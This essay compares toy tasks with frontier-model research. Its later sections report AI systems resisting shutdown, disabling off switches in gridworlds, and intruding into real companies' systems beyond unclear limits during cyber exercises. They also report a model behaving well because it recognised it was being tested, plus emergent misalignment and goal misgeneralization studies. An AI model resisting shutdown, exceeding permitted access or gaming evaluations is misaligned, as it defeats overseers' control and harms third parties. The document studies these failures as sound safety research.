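A toy task should have few confounding factors. In associative recall, a network has to return the value that followed a given key earlier in its input. Earlier work had found that Mamba, a network that compresses its input into a memory of fixed size, is very sensitive to the learning rate on this task, so a comparison at one rate could make it look incapable. *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports a test over many rates. Networks of Mamba's type did well over a wide range of rates, but some networks that combined many layers of this type with a few Transformer layers did well only in a narrow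 range.

Repetition should be cheap, since a single run may owe its result to its random seed. This is one attraction of MNIST-1D.

Finally, a toy task should be able to produce evidence against the hypothesis. Researchers can check this by writing down, before the first run, which result would make them abandon the hypothesis.

### Where these properties conflict

Few tasks have all six properties. Tasks with a known solution often don't resemble natural data. Theorists can solve the equations of training when the inputs are independent random numbers, but words depend on one another in ways that nobody has fully described. Simon and colleagues list a theory of natural data among their open directions, and ask which few statistics of a dataset a network mostly learns from. One compromise is to keep some properties of natural data and generate the rest, as Allen-Zhu and Li did by putting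 random facts into English sentences.

A task that takes little compute can also be too easy. *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* (2026) objects that a widely used associative recall task is easy to solve and reveals little about performance at scale. *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026) defends such tasks, citing evidence that the ranking of architectures on a set of small tasks, including recall and copying, predicts their ranking in large-scale language modelling. Both could be right, since a task may separate weak architectures from adequate ones without separating the best from each other.

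### Sparse parity

Sparse parity has most of the six properties. The input is a string of n bits, each +1 or −1 at random, and the label is the product of k of them. The network has to learn which k bits matter. For n = 40 and k = 3, there are 40 × 39 × 38/6 = 9,880 candidate subsets.

A few examples contain enough information to identify the right subset. A wrong subset agrees with each label half the time, so after 20 examples the expected number of wrong subsets that still fit is 9,879/2²⁰, or about 0.01. Finding the right subset is the hard part. A guess that includes two of the three correct bits predicts the label no better than a guess that includes none, so the learner never finds out that it is getting closer. A learner that works only from noisy averages over the data, as gradient descent does, needs on the order of nᵏ of them. (Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving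 linear equations, is much faster if the labels contain no errors.)

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained two-layer networks of several widths, single neurons with unusual activation functions, and small Transformers on this task. For n up to 30 and k up to 4, nearly all the designs solved it in at least 5 of 25 runs at one or more learning rates. They did so with batches of anywhere from 1 to 1,024 examples, except that the Transformers and the narrowest two-layer networks needed at least 16. For most designs, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly.

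One explanation is that the network changes its weights at random until it happens on the right subset. This hypothesis makes testable predictions. About 7% of runs should finish within a tenth of the median time, but Barak and colleagues saw none finish that early in a million runs. If neurons searched independently, a network with ten times as many should finish about ten times sooner, but on the task with 40 bits, three of them relevant, extra width eventually stopped shortening the training time. Training time also depended heavily on the initial weights and much less on the random batches.

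An exactly solvable network shows what happens during the plateau. Suppose 300 bits fall into three groups of 100, with one relevant bit in each group. The network takes a weighted sum of each group and multiplies the three sums. Every weight starts at 1, and the loss rewards agreement between output and label. The irrelevant weights stay at 1 on average, while each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other two. The weights in the two-weight network scale each other's gradients in much the same way. If each relevant weight has size a, then da/dt = a², so a = 1/(1 − t).

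| Time | Each relevant weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.2% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 66% |
| 0.97 | 33 | 99.9% |

Halfway through training, the relevant weights have doubled, but the effect of each is still mixed with the effects of 99 others, and accuracy has hardly changed. A researcher who knows which bits matter can see progress in the weights long before it appears in the loss.

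An ordinary ReLU neuron also receives a useful signal from the first step. Suppose the label is the product of two of 41 bits, each +1 or -1, and the neuron's weights all equal 1, so it fires when most bits are +1. The gradient for each weight depends on the average of the label times that weight's bit, over the inputs that make the neuron fire. For a relevant bit, this product equals the other relevant bit, which is +1 more often than -1 on those inputs. For an irrelevant bit, it is a product of three different bits, and its average is close to zero. The first average is 39 times as large as the second in magnitude.

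With a big enough batch, the relevant bits stand out in a single gradient. Barak and colleagues' theorem for ordinary networks assumes batches on the order of nᵏ examples, about 810,000 for n = 30 and k = 4. Their experiments succeeded with far smaller batches, often of a single example, and the theorem doesn't explain why. They also found that the largest change in any weight from its starting value showed progress during the plateau and looked different when a network trained on pure noise.

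Varying the difficulty also revealed a limit of the result. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of n on small problems, but faster than that power law predicted on larger ones. Researchers can also fix the number of training examples, and the networks grokked when trained on a small set with weight decay.

Sparse parity is unsuitable for studying questions that depend on the statistics of natural language, such as how word frequencies affect the order of learning or which exponent a scaling law should have. Its bits are independent and equally common, unlike words. Knowing only some of the relevant bits doesn't improve predictions in parity, whereas a language model can beat chance by learning only which words are common. Barak and colleagues left open whether realistic tasks contain subproblems like parity. If some do, a flat loss in a language model could hide the same kind of progress,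 but researchers would have to demonstrate that progress in the language model itself.

### Artificial tasks for comparing architectures

Allen-Zhu uses toy tasks more practically, to choose between language model designs. In the 2025 part of *Physics of Language Models*, he excludes recall and copying because he wants tasks that need many layers of processing. He also wants the network to answer without writing out intermediate steps, since these would break a hard problem into easy ones. He avoids testing on inputs longer than those in training because those results vary too much between seeds. Finally, he wants tasks to be relevant in practice, which rules out skills better left to a calculator, such as adding ten-digit numbers.

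He designed five tasks:

- Depo tests how many links a network can follow. Given C→D, A→B, D→A and B→C, the element two steps after B is D. Real examples contain up to 375 links in random order.
- Brevo asks for everything that a given item depends on, listed in a valid order.
- Capo measures how many facts from invented biographies a network stores.
- Mano tests arithmetic modulo 23, for which the network has to memorize the tables and combine several operations.
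- Lano uses sentences from an artificial grammar in which single symbols are ambiguous.

The argument for these tasks is that small runs on ordinary text are noisy. Changing only the random seed moved many benchmark scores by 1 to 4 percentage points, so a design that improves a score by 2 points is hard to detect. On the artificial tasks, one design may score 90% and another 5%. An ordinary 12-layer Transformer scored near zero on a four-step version of Depo, but with Canon layers, which connect neighbouring tokens, it exceeded 50% on an eight-step version.

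The training data must be designed as carefully as the test. A network that never sees two-step problems may learn three-step ones only after a long and unpredictable delay, so Allen-Zhu included more small problems than large ones. The results were still somewhat noisy. On the Mano task, smaller networks sometimes beat larger ones even after he took the best of several runs, so he compared most designs at four sizes and on three versions of each task.

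### Testing the predictions on ordinary text

The 2026 part of *Physics of Language Models* reports 64 training runs on ordinary text. Many used linear models, which, like Mamba, compress earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory. A Transformer instead keeps all of those tokens available.

| Prediction from the artificial tasks | 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 1.3–8 billion parameters, 1–2 trillion tokens |
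|---|---|---|
| Canon layers improve Transformers | No clear gain | Gain in every matched comparison |
| With Canon layers, the simplest linear model matches a more elaborate one | Differences within the noise | Average scores within 0.3 points |
| Linear models retrieve information from their input less reliably | Visible but less convincing | Clear at every size |
| Linear models learn multi-step retrieval more slowly | All models close to guessing | Nearly all models close to guessing |

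Canon layers raised the average score on 13 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.5 points. At 8 billion parameters, the improved Transformer needed about 30% fewer training tokens to match the ordinary one's final score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and problem solving. In the retrieval test, models had to find one of five people's birth years scattered through 500 tokens of unrelated text. Transformers got at least 99.5% right, while linear models got between 72% and 98%, even though the linear models' average scores on standard benchmarks were as good or better.

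These are successes for the artificial tasks, especially since one such run costs 100 to 1,000 times less than a large run, which costs roughly $100,000 for 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. But the tasks predicted the direction of the Canon effect much better than its size. With Canon, models followed two to four times as many links on Depo but gained about one point on the benchmarks.

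The large runs also had confounding factors. The improved Transformers used a different position encoding, which represents the order of tokens, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Canon layers. The large runs also used both more and better text, and Allen-Zhu says he can't tell which made the gain visible.

The multi-step prediction is the most contentious. The test gave three people's birth years, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of one of those others. Guessing among the three years is right 33% of the time, and only the Transformers with 8 billion parameters did clearly better, at about 50%. Allen-Zhu concludes that the differences revealed by the artificial tasks don't show up in ordinary training. This is plausible, because the benefit of Canon layers also did not appear until he trained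 for longer on better text. But anyone can explain away a null result by calling the experiment insensitive, and the prediction remains untested on ordinary text. He recommends adding multi-step examples to training text anyway, and training both kinds of model on such a mixture would test the prediction fairly.

Another objection is that success on one task doesn't establish the broader capability it is supposed to represent, as Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tasklets*. Studies of recall, for example, differ in whether a model answers one query or many, and some use keys that span several tokens or sit among distractors. Zuhri and colleagues therefore collected 16 tasks from earlier papers, including variants of the same skill, and tested 24 architectures on all of them under the same conditions. By this standard, Depo measures how well a network follows links in a shuffled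 list, and calling it a test of "reasoning depth" needs evidence from other tasks. Allen-Zhu's two versions of Depo, with short and long names for the items, are only a small step towards this.

### Simple for the researcher, hard for the network

Simon and colleagues advise newcomers to run experiments often and to make them "as simple and revealing as possible". They think a useful idea about a type of problem is generally worth more than a difficult theorem, though they warn that conference reviewers may disagree. Simple experiments are compatible with Allen-Zhu's rule against shallow tasks, because a task can be simple for the researcher but hard for the network. Depo, which takes one sentence to explain, and sparse parity are both examples.

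The larger difference is in the researchers' goals. Simon and colleagues put scientific understanding ahead of performance, whereas Allen-Zhu mostly uses tasks to rank designs. Engineers can use a ranking even if nobody can explain it. For sparse parity, theorists can show by calculation why a simplified network's accuracy stays flat and then rises. Nobody has a comparable calculation for a 12-layer Transformer learning Depo, so it is harder to predict when results from that experiment should carry over to another setting.

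### Questions to ask about a toy task

- What would a correct solution look like inside the network, and could you recognize it?
- Can you make the task harder in small steps until every network fails?
- Has anybody seen the same effect in a large network?
- When you change the factor you are studying, what else changes with it?
- How much do results vary between seeds, and how many runs can you afford?
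- Which result would make you give up your hypothesis?
- What does the task leave out of natural data, and could the effect depend on it?

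## What do gridworlds and other toy environments show about AI alignment?

Researchers usually choose a toy task to reproduce an effect that large networks already show. This is harder in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, because some of the failures that worry researchers haven't happened yet. So they build small environments or models in which a failure does happen. A single example shows that the failure is possible. To show that ordinary training produces it, researchers need a training setup that developers might really use. To show that it is likely in deployed systems, they have to measure how often it happens under realistic conditions.

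### Failures that the designers wrote in

Much of the early work used reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that earn a numerical reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) described environments for eight safety problems. The agent moves one cell at a time on a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells. It typically loses a point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal. Each environment also has a performance score, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designers actually want.

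In one environment, a box stands between the agent and the goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. This route earns a reward of 45 and a more careful one earns 43, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which still uses five of these gridworlds. The performance score subtracts 10 for a cornered box, so the short route scores 35.

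Another environment has an off switch. The direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42, but it passes through a cell that stops the agent half the time and holds it there until the episode ends, for a total of −100. The direct route averages −29. If the agent first steps on a button that disables the interruption, it needs 12 steps and earns 38. The designers want an agent that ignores the button, but pressing it earns 67 points more on average.

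Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment. In four environments, both earned high rewards but had poor performance scores. For example, they ignored what happened to the box and took a forbidden shortcut whenever a simulated supervisor was absent. In a gardening task, they put a bucket over their heads, which made every tomato plant look watered. A2C also learned to press the button that disabled the off switch, while Rainbow ignored it, as theory predicted. Rainbow's result required a small change to the algorithm, so that it learned from the action it actually took when an interruption overrode its choice.

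The designers built the failure into these environments by leaving something out of the reward. Simple arithmetic shows that the unsafe route earns more reward, so an agent that takes it has learned exactly what its training rewarded. Leike and colleagues expected the failures because neither algorithm could account for a missing part of the reward. The gridworlds make the problem concrete, but they can't show how often developers of real systems leave out something similar.

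The gridworlds also include problems in which the reward is correct. In one, an agent learns to walk around a lake of lava and is then tested on maps where the edge of the lake has moved by one cell. Rainbow agents averaged −72.5 on the test maps, and A2C agents averaged −78.5. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. These agents failed because they became incompetent, which is less worrying than competently pursuing the wrong goal.

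Leike and colleagues suggested using the gridworlds as minimal safety checks, because an algorithm that behaves unsafely in such a simple world is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one. This argument applies better to agents that start with no knowledge than to language models, which have been trained on a great deal of text about broken vases and emergency stops. A language model might misinterpret a grid of symbols and still handle the corresponding real task well. The 2026 study therefore pairs its gridworlds with written versions of realistic jobs, such as moving a database or reviewing a company's compliance with rules, so researchers can check whether results carry over.

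### A failure that came from training

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that pursued the wrong goal even though its reward was correct. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent still crossed the level skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization: the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal.

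The misleading pattern was already part of the game. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which reproduced the result, notes that CoinRun puts the coin at the right-hand end of the level by default. The game's designers built it to test how well agents generalize to new levels, and the levels vary a great deal in other ways.

An agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident, so its success rate means little without a comparison. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The first agent may have done better only because it was more skilled at avoiding monsters and lava.

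It is also hard to say exactly which goal the agent learned. It might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than simply moving right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going. However, the training method also uses a second component, the critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the component that chooses the agent's actions.

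Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In the replication, scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough. But when Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, the agents kept heading for the corner unless the cheese could appear across quite a large region during training. How much variety an agent needs therefore depends on the environment, and we can't work out from CoinRun how much a language model would need.

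CoinRun supports the claim that ordinary training can produce a wrong goal, at least in small agents. According to Langosco and colleagues, this happens only if training is varied enough to teach robust skills and some easier goal coincides with the intended one during training but not afterwards. They think most real problems meet both conditions. This is plausible, but meeting them doesn't guarantee a wrong goal, because what an agent learns also depends on which patterns its network learns most easily. Those patterns may be different for a network that plays video games from pixels than for a language model.

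Langosco and colleagues also tried to define what it means for an agent to have a goal. They compare how probable the agent's movements would be if it were pursuing some goal and if it were following an arbitrary rule. In a gridworld, this gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent walking to the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for one that had memorized a path and got lost. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so researchers who attribute goals to language models have to rely on less exact definitions.

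### Building misaligned models on purpose

In 2023, researchers had almost no examples, even toy ones, of the deceptive AI systems they worried about. Anthropic's post *Model Organisms of Misalignment* proposed demonstrating the ingredients separately, such as a misaligned goal, deception, and a model's awareness that it is in training, and then combining them. With such examples, researchers could find out what causes each failure and whether existing safety methods detect or remove it.

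*Model Organisms of Misalignment* distinguishes four degrees of realism:

| What researchers find | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The model misbehaves after explicit training or prompting to do so | The failure is possible |
| It misbehaves in a setup chosen to make the failure more likely | Training can produce the failure |
| It misbehaves after training much like a developer's own | Ordinary training produces the failure |
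| It misbehaves even though training was meant to prevent it | The failure may be likely in practice |

Researchers would start in the top row and gradually give the model less help. The amount of help it still needs is a rough measure of how far away the real failure is. For example, they might tell a model to pursue an odd goal once it is deployed, label each conversation as training or deployment, and train it to be helpful. If the odd goal survives training, they can repeat the experiment without the labels and see whether the model can still tell training from deployment.

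The post argues that the results would be useful either way, since great difficulty in producing misaligned models would suggest that alignment is easier than expected. But researchers could also fail because current models lack some necessary ability, an objection the post itself raises. The post rightly recommends repeating the experiments on each new generation of models, since a failure to find the problem is only temporary reassurance if later models could have that ability.

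### Do the measurements support the claims?

Some of the best-known model organisms show emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025. Researchers usually measure it as the percentage of answers that another language model classifies as misaligned.

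In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) rescored the same answers with different judges and different rules for borderline scores, and that percentage ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Many of the studies they reviewed rely on about 50 questions, and some on fewer than ten.

They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on harmless but unusual data. After training on unpopular tastes in art and design, 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on toilet humour and similar themes, 4.52% did. A rate of 5% after training on harmful data would therefore be weak evidence that the harmfulness mattered, but a rate of 40% would be hard to explain by the data's unusualness alone. The misaligned answers are still real, and these results suggest that many kinds of unusual fine-tuning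 can weaken a model's safety training.

Gupta and colleagues also criticize the use of words such as "deception" without a definition. *AIs will be used in “unhinged” configurations*, a forum post, describes a test prompt in which the model plays a secret service agent and the president asks it about a security breach. A model that denies the breach may be deceiving someone or playing the part it was given. Tools that look for deception in a model's internal values have a similar problem. Gupta and colleagues gave two of these detectors honest examples that resembled deception, such as sarcasm or an actor rehearsing a deceptive line, and the detectors often raised false alarms.

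Ward's advice to build model organisms by several independent methods therefore applies to testing detectors too. A collection of test models also needs honest models that look suspicious, because otherwise a detector that responds to dramatic scenarios would pass every test.

One reply to such criticism is that society can't always wait for strong evidence. Demands for more evidence helped delay regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels. Gupta and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify precautions such as monitoring and incident reporting, and object only to calling it settled. This seems right for model organisms too, since merely showing that a failure is possible is reason enough to look for it.

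### Resisting shutdown

Researchers at the nonprofit Palisade Research reported that some language models interfere with a mechanism about to shut them down. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* describes more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many readers took the early results as a sign of self-preservation.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined a similar setup, in which a model works through a series of maths problems and must submit its answers at the end. Partway through, it learns that asking for the next problem will shut it down, so it can't both comply and finish. The researchers ran 1,000 episodes with Gemini 2.5 Pro under each of several conditions.

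| What the model was told | Episodes in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| The original instructions, with shutdown only after the task | 100% |

The model complied in 7% of episodes, but the researchers counted every other action, including saving its work, as a failure to comply, so the other 93% were not necessarily sabotage. When the model didn't comply, its written reasoning referred to the unfinished task. In a third of those episodes, the reasoning also included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, complied in all 500 episodes that used the clearer instructions.

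The researchers concluded that conflicting instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive, though they don't rule out a mild preference for staying on. Their samples could also have missed rare failures, since a model that disobeyed once in a thousand episodes on average would still have a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 episodes without a failure. Palisade's clearer instructions reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it, and in Google DeepMind's tests they worked less well than Google DeepMind's own instructions.

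A commenter objected to the analysis, arguing that a capable system can resist shutdown without valuing its own survival. It only has to notice that it can't finish its task once it is off, and that reasoning applies to almost any task. One of the investigators replied that the model was concerned only with the task in front of it, and that nothing in the experiment required a more general tendency. The investigator is right that the experiment gives no reason to suppose a survival drive. But the commenter's concern still applies, because interfering with an off switch is a problem even if the model does it only to finish some maths problems. The off-switch gridworld has the same structure, with a goal square in place of the maths problems.

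### Are real deployments any less strange?

*AIs will be used in “unhinged” configurations* defends such tests against the common criticism that no sensible person would give a model such contradictory instructions. It argues that people already use AI in very strange ways. Programmers leave coding agents running unattended overnight in a loop that repeats the same instruction until the task is done. System prompts contain instructions in all capitals. Software bugs can leave a model producing thousands of words of repetitive reasoning while it still has access to its tools. Some models without up-to-date information also don't accept that recent events are real, and may treat a genuine request as fiction.

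These examples weaken the objection that a scenario is too odd to matter, but they don't show that any particular odd scenario will occur. The post's author connects them more with accidents than with models pursuing their own goals.

Anthropic (2026) analysed four incidents from that year in which its Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Their prompts didn't specify which systems they were allowed to touch. The situation resembled an alignment test, though nobody had designed it as one, because it combined a difficult task, unclear limits and conflicting signs about whether anything was real.

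One model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized in its written reasoning that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic replayed the episode from key moments and changed what the model saw.

| Change to the episode | Continued to interact with the company's systems | Of which tried to change, scan or get past protections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
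| Further evidence that the company was real | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| An instruction that access was prohibited | 0% | 0% |

A clear instruction stopped the behaviour, as in the shutdown experiment. Google DeepMind's researchers classify such problems as accident risk, while Anthropic calls its models' behaviour misaligned because they recklessly pursued their tasks. The disagreement is partly about terminology. In both cases the model did something harmful or unwanted that a clearer instruction would have prevented, but people who write instructions can't foresee every case.

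Unclear instructions explain the most serious incident less well. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not. Making the evidence clearer led it to acknowledge possible harm more often but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic first reported that its models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, but later wrote that it had inferred too much from the models' own statements. Gupta and colleagues had warned against the same mistake in experiments.

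### What the incidents say about toy tests

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed behaviour this severe. None had used a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits. When Anthropic built a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. An artificial environment could therefore reproduce the failure, but only after someone knew which conditions to include. Anthropic is also cautious about the lower figure, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was a simulation.

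Even real incidents are weak evidence of how likely such failures are in ordinary use. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, but only 9.2 million of them showed possible signs of internet access. Its models had also run without their usual safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, had a similar incident in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the agents had open internet access and some of their safety filters were off. The technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, records 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts at two challenges, with no known harm. It does not establish how far the model recognized that its targets were real people.

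Souly, Kirk and colleagues got a different result in a more ordinary setting. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, they tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, although two of the models often refused to take part. Researchers should therefore report a failure rate together with the task, permissions and safeguards, just as they should describe the grid when reporting a gridworld result.

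Anthropic has since made the simulated exercise a standard part of its testing. Leike and colleagues warned in 2017 that an agent trained to fit their gridworlds would not count as progress, and the same applies here, because a model could learn to pass this exercise and still behave recklessly elsewhere. Anthropic reports that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation held back from training. That is better evidence than a higher score on the exercise itself, although the people who wrote the evaluation already knew about the incidents.

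## Should research begin with toy models or with frontier models?

Anthropic could build a simulated exercise that reproduced its models' recklessness only because it had learned from real incidents which conditions to include. This is one reason to start research with frontier models, the most capable models available at a given time. The reason to start with toy models is that researchers can find causes more easily in a system they can solve or retrain.

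### Starting with the most capable models

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies how networks work internally, announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer them completely. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises researchers to explore in "robustly useful" settings, which resemble important aspects of future systems and are likely to contain interesting behaviour. Examples include models that reason at length before answering and deployed models that deceive people. The team excludes toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, and constructed model organisms, because researchers using them could too easily end up studying quirks that don't generalize.

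This exclusion applies to open-ended exploration. The team still supports model organisms that test one specific property. It also accepts that some toy projects are excellent, but wants a stronger case for them. Neel Nanda, who runs the team, led a toy-model study himself, on the small Transformer that adds modulo 113.

The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) is Anthropic's testing of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests found a misalignment rate of 0%, but the model had become much better at recognizing tests and was behaving well in order to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic computed the difference between the model's hidden values on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. When the team subtracted this difference, called a steering vector, from the hidden values during the tests, the misalignment rate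 rose to about 8%. Subtracting the vector might have caused some of the misbehaviour instead of revealing it, but Google DeepMind doubts this.

A toy model could hardly have replaced Sonnet here, because models before 2025 showed very little of this behaviour. The frontier-first strategy assumes that some important behaviour, like this, appears only in capable models. It also assumes that the first dangerous AI systems will be fairly similar to current language models. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it especially values work that would help if artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board, arrives in two to five years.

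### Proxy tasks and the sparse autoencoder lesson

Even a frontier model is a stand-in for the future models that the team wants to make safe, so the team uses proxy tasks, which have measurable results on today's models and track a goal that nobody can test yet. For example, if the goal is to find hidden aims in future AI systems, one group can train a hidden aim into a model and ask another to find it. A proxy task is good only if success would make researchers more confident of reaching the real goal. It can also mislead people who optimize for it too hard. A lie detector that recognizes only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and still miss strategic deception.

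The team came to value proxy tasks after spending much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, the method researchers used to extract features from Claude 3 Sonnet. At first the team measured how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct a model's hidden values with a given number of directions. The scores improved, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what researchers could do with a smaller error. Nanda says he learned little in the first half of that year.

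Proxy tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few autoencoder directions would cope better with unfamiliar data than a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the hidden values, but this was mostly false. One later study found autoencoders better than probes at detecting personal information, though they did worse than probes on the English-only data. Results on unlearning were also poor. Autoencoders were useful when researchers didn't know what to look for. For instance, researchers used them to find that language models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or place. The team concluded that the technique was useful but didn't justify the effort the field was putting into it.

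This experience supports using proxy tasks more than it supports starting with frontier models. Researchers had already applied autoencoders to large language models, but using a realistic model didn't make the reconstruction score meaningful. Researchers who start with toy models can also use proxy tasks. Allen-Zhu similarly used artificial tasks to predict which designs would work better on ordinary text.

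Success on a proxy task doesn't guarantee understanding either. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* discusses tools that explain a model's hidden activations in words. Such a tool may be useful and still describe reasoning that never took place in the model.

### Does richer training change how a network generalizes?

A second argument against toy models is that networks learn differently when their training is more varied. *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, an essay on the relationship between the two fields, warns that the best solution to a toy problem may not be the best solution for a system that has to solve many problems. It cites several controlled experiments:

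- Misra and Mahowald removed a grammatical construction from language models' training text. The models could still generalize to it from related constructions, and they did so better when those constructions had appeared with more varied words.
- Agents learned strategies for working out cause and effect. How well they handled new causal structures depended on how varied the structures in training had been.
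- Felix Hill and colleagues kept the same division between training and test phrases but changed the setting in which agents learned them. Agents in an interactive 3D world reached 100% accuracy on new combinations of words, and did much better than those that learned from still images.
- Raventós and Paul trained Transformers on regression problems and varied how many different problems the networks saw.

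In one experiment, a network reads several pairs of numbers, x and y, generated by a hidden rule such as y = wx plus noise, and has to predict the next y without changing its weights. When trained on only a few rules, it predicts as if the hidden rule must be one of them, but once training includes enough different rules, it predicts almost as if any rule were possible.

Suppose training included only the slopes w = −1 and w = 1. The network then receives ten new pairs in which x is always 1 and y averages 0.3, with a noise variance of 1. If w must be one of the two training slopes, the best estimate of it is 0.995. If the training slopes instead came from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the best estimate is 0.27, much closer to the observed average of 0.3. A researcher who studied only the first network might conclude that Transformers can only choose among memorized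 rules.

But Raventós and Paul's experiment is itself a toy model, with artificial data and an exact answer to compare against. It shows that a toy setting can mislead when its training data are too uniform, and that researchers can discover this by varying the diversity of the data within the toy setting. Hill's results may also apply only to agents that act in an environment. According to the essay, there is little controlled evidence that such experience improves language models on language alone.

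The essay also criticizes researchers who design a task with exactly the structure their theory predicts. A system built for logical inference will do well on a logic puzzle, but this doesn't show that people use logical inference in most situations. The essay recommends changing either the task or the solution while keeping the other fixed, and checking that a solution can scale to many tasks. It still describes toy problems as a useful place to start.

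One reader objected that simple experiments in cognitive science usually test people who have had a lifetime of rich experience. This objection applies to AI experiments that train a network in a simple environment, but not to Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment, which put a richly trained model in one.

### Starting with systems that researchers can solve

Simon and colleagues' comparison with the hydrogen atom suggests why simple systems might be worth solving first. Hydrogen has one electron, and physicists can solve its equations exactly. Helium has two electrons that repel each other, and its equations have no comparably simple solution. The hydrogen solution describes helium poorly by itself, but it is a good starting point for corrections. If physicists ignore the repulsion, the hydrogen formula implies that removing both electrons takes 108.8 electronvolts, whereas the measured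 value is 79.0. Including the average repulsion gives 74.8, and also allowing each electron to partly shield the nucleus from the other gives 77.5.

Simon and colleagues argue that solvable networks keep many characteristic behaviours of deep learning, including plateaus and a strong dependence on the initial weights. This is their answer to the reasonable objection that a linear network is too primitive to explain a language model. Some realistic training may even be close to a solvable case, as fine-tuning seems to be. They add that a complete theory would have to cover the simple settings too, so solutions found there could become its first pieces.

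This is a good defence of studying solvable networks, but it doesn't show that the results can be extended to language models. Physicists knew which force they had left out of the first helium calculation and how to add it back. Theorists can make similar corrections for finite width, but not for the structure of natural text. Simon and colleagues also expect their theory to fail in many small, handcrafted cases, so researchers need a way to tell those cases from the ones a complete theory should cover.

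Liu proposes that researchers first catalogue what simple networks do on simple data, then study complex networks on the same kind of data, and finally move to natural data. He expects the second stage to be almost trivial after the first, because researchers would combine familiar parts and correct for their interactions. This seems too optimistic, since combining Mamba-type and Transformer layers in the recall experiments described earlier made some networks much more sensitive to the learning rate. Liu considers the third stage the hardest because researchers would have to understand the data, which takes expertise from other fields.

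Four days after Google DeepMind's post, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which argues that AGI will probably look very different from current models. Researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when a new design will break it. The post compares this to finding a software bug with a debugger instead of printing messages and guessing.

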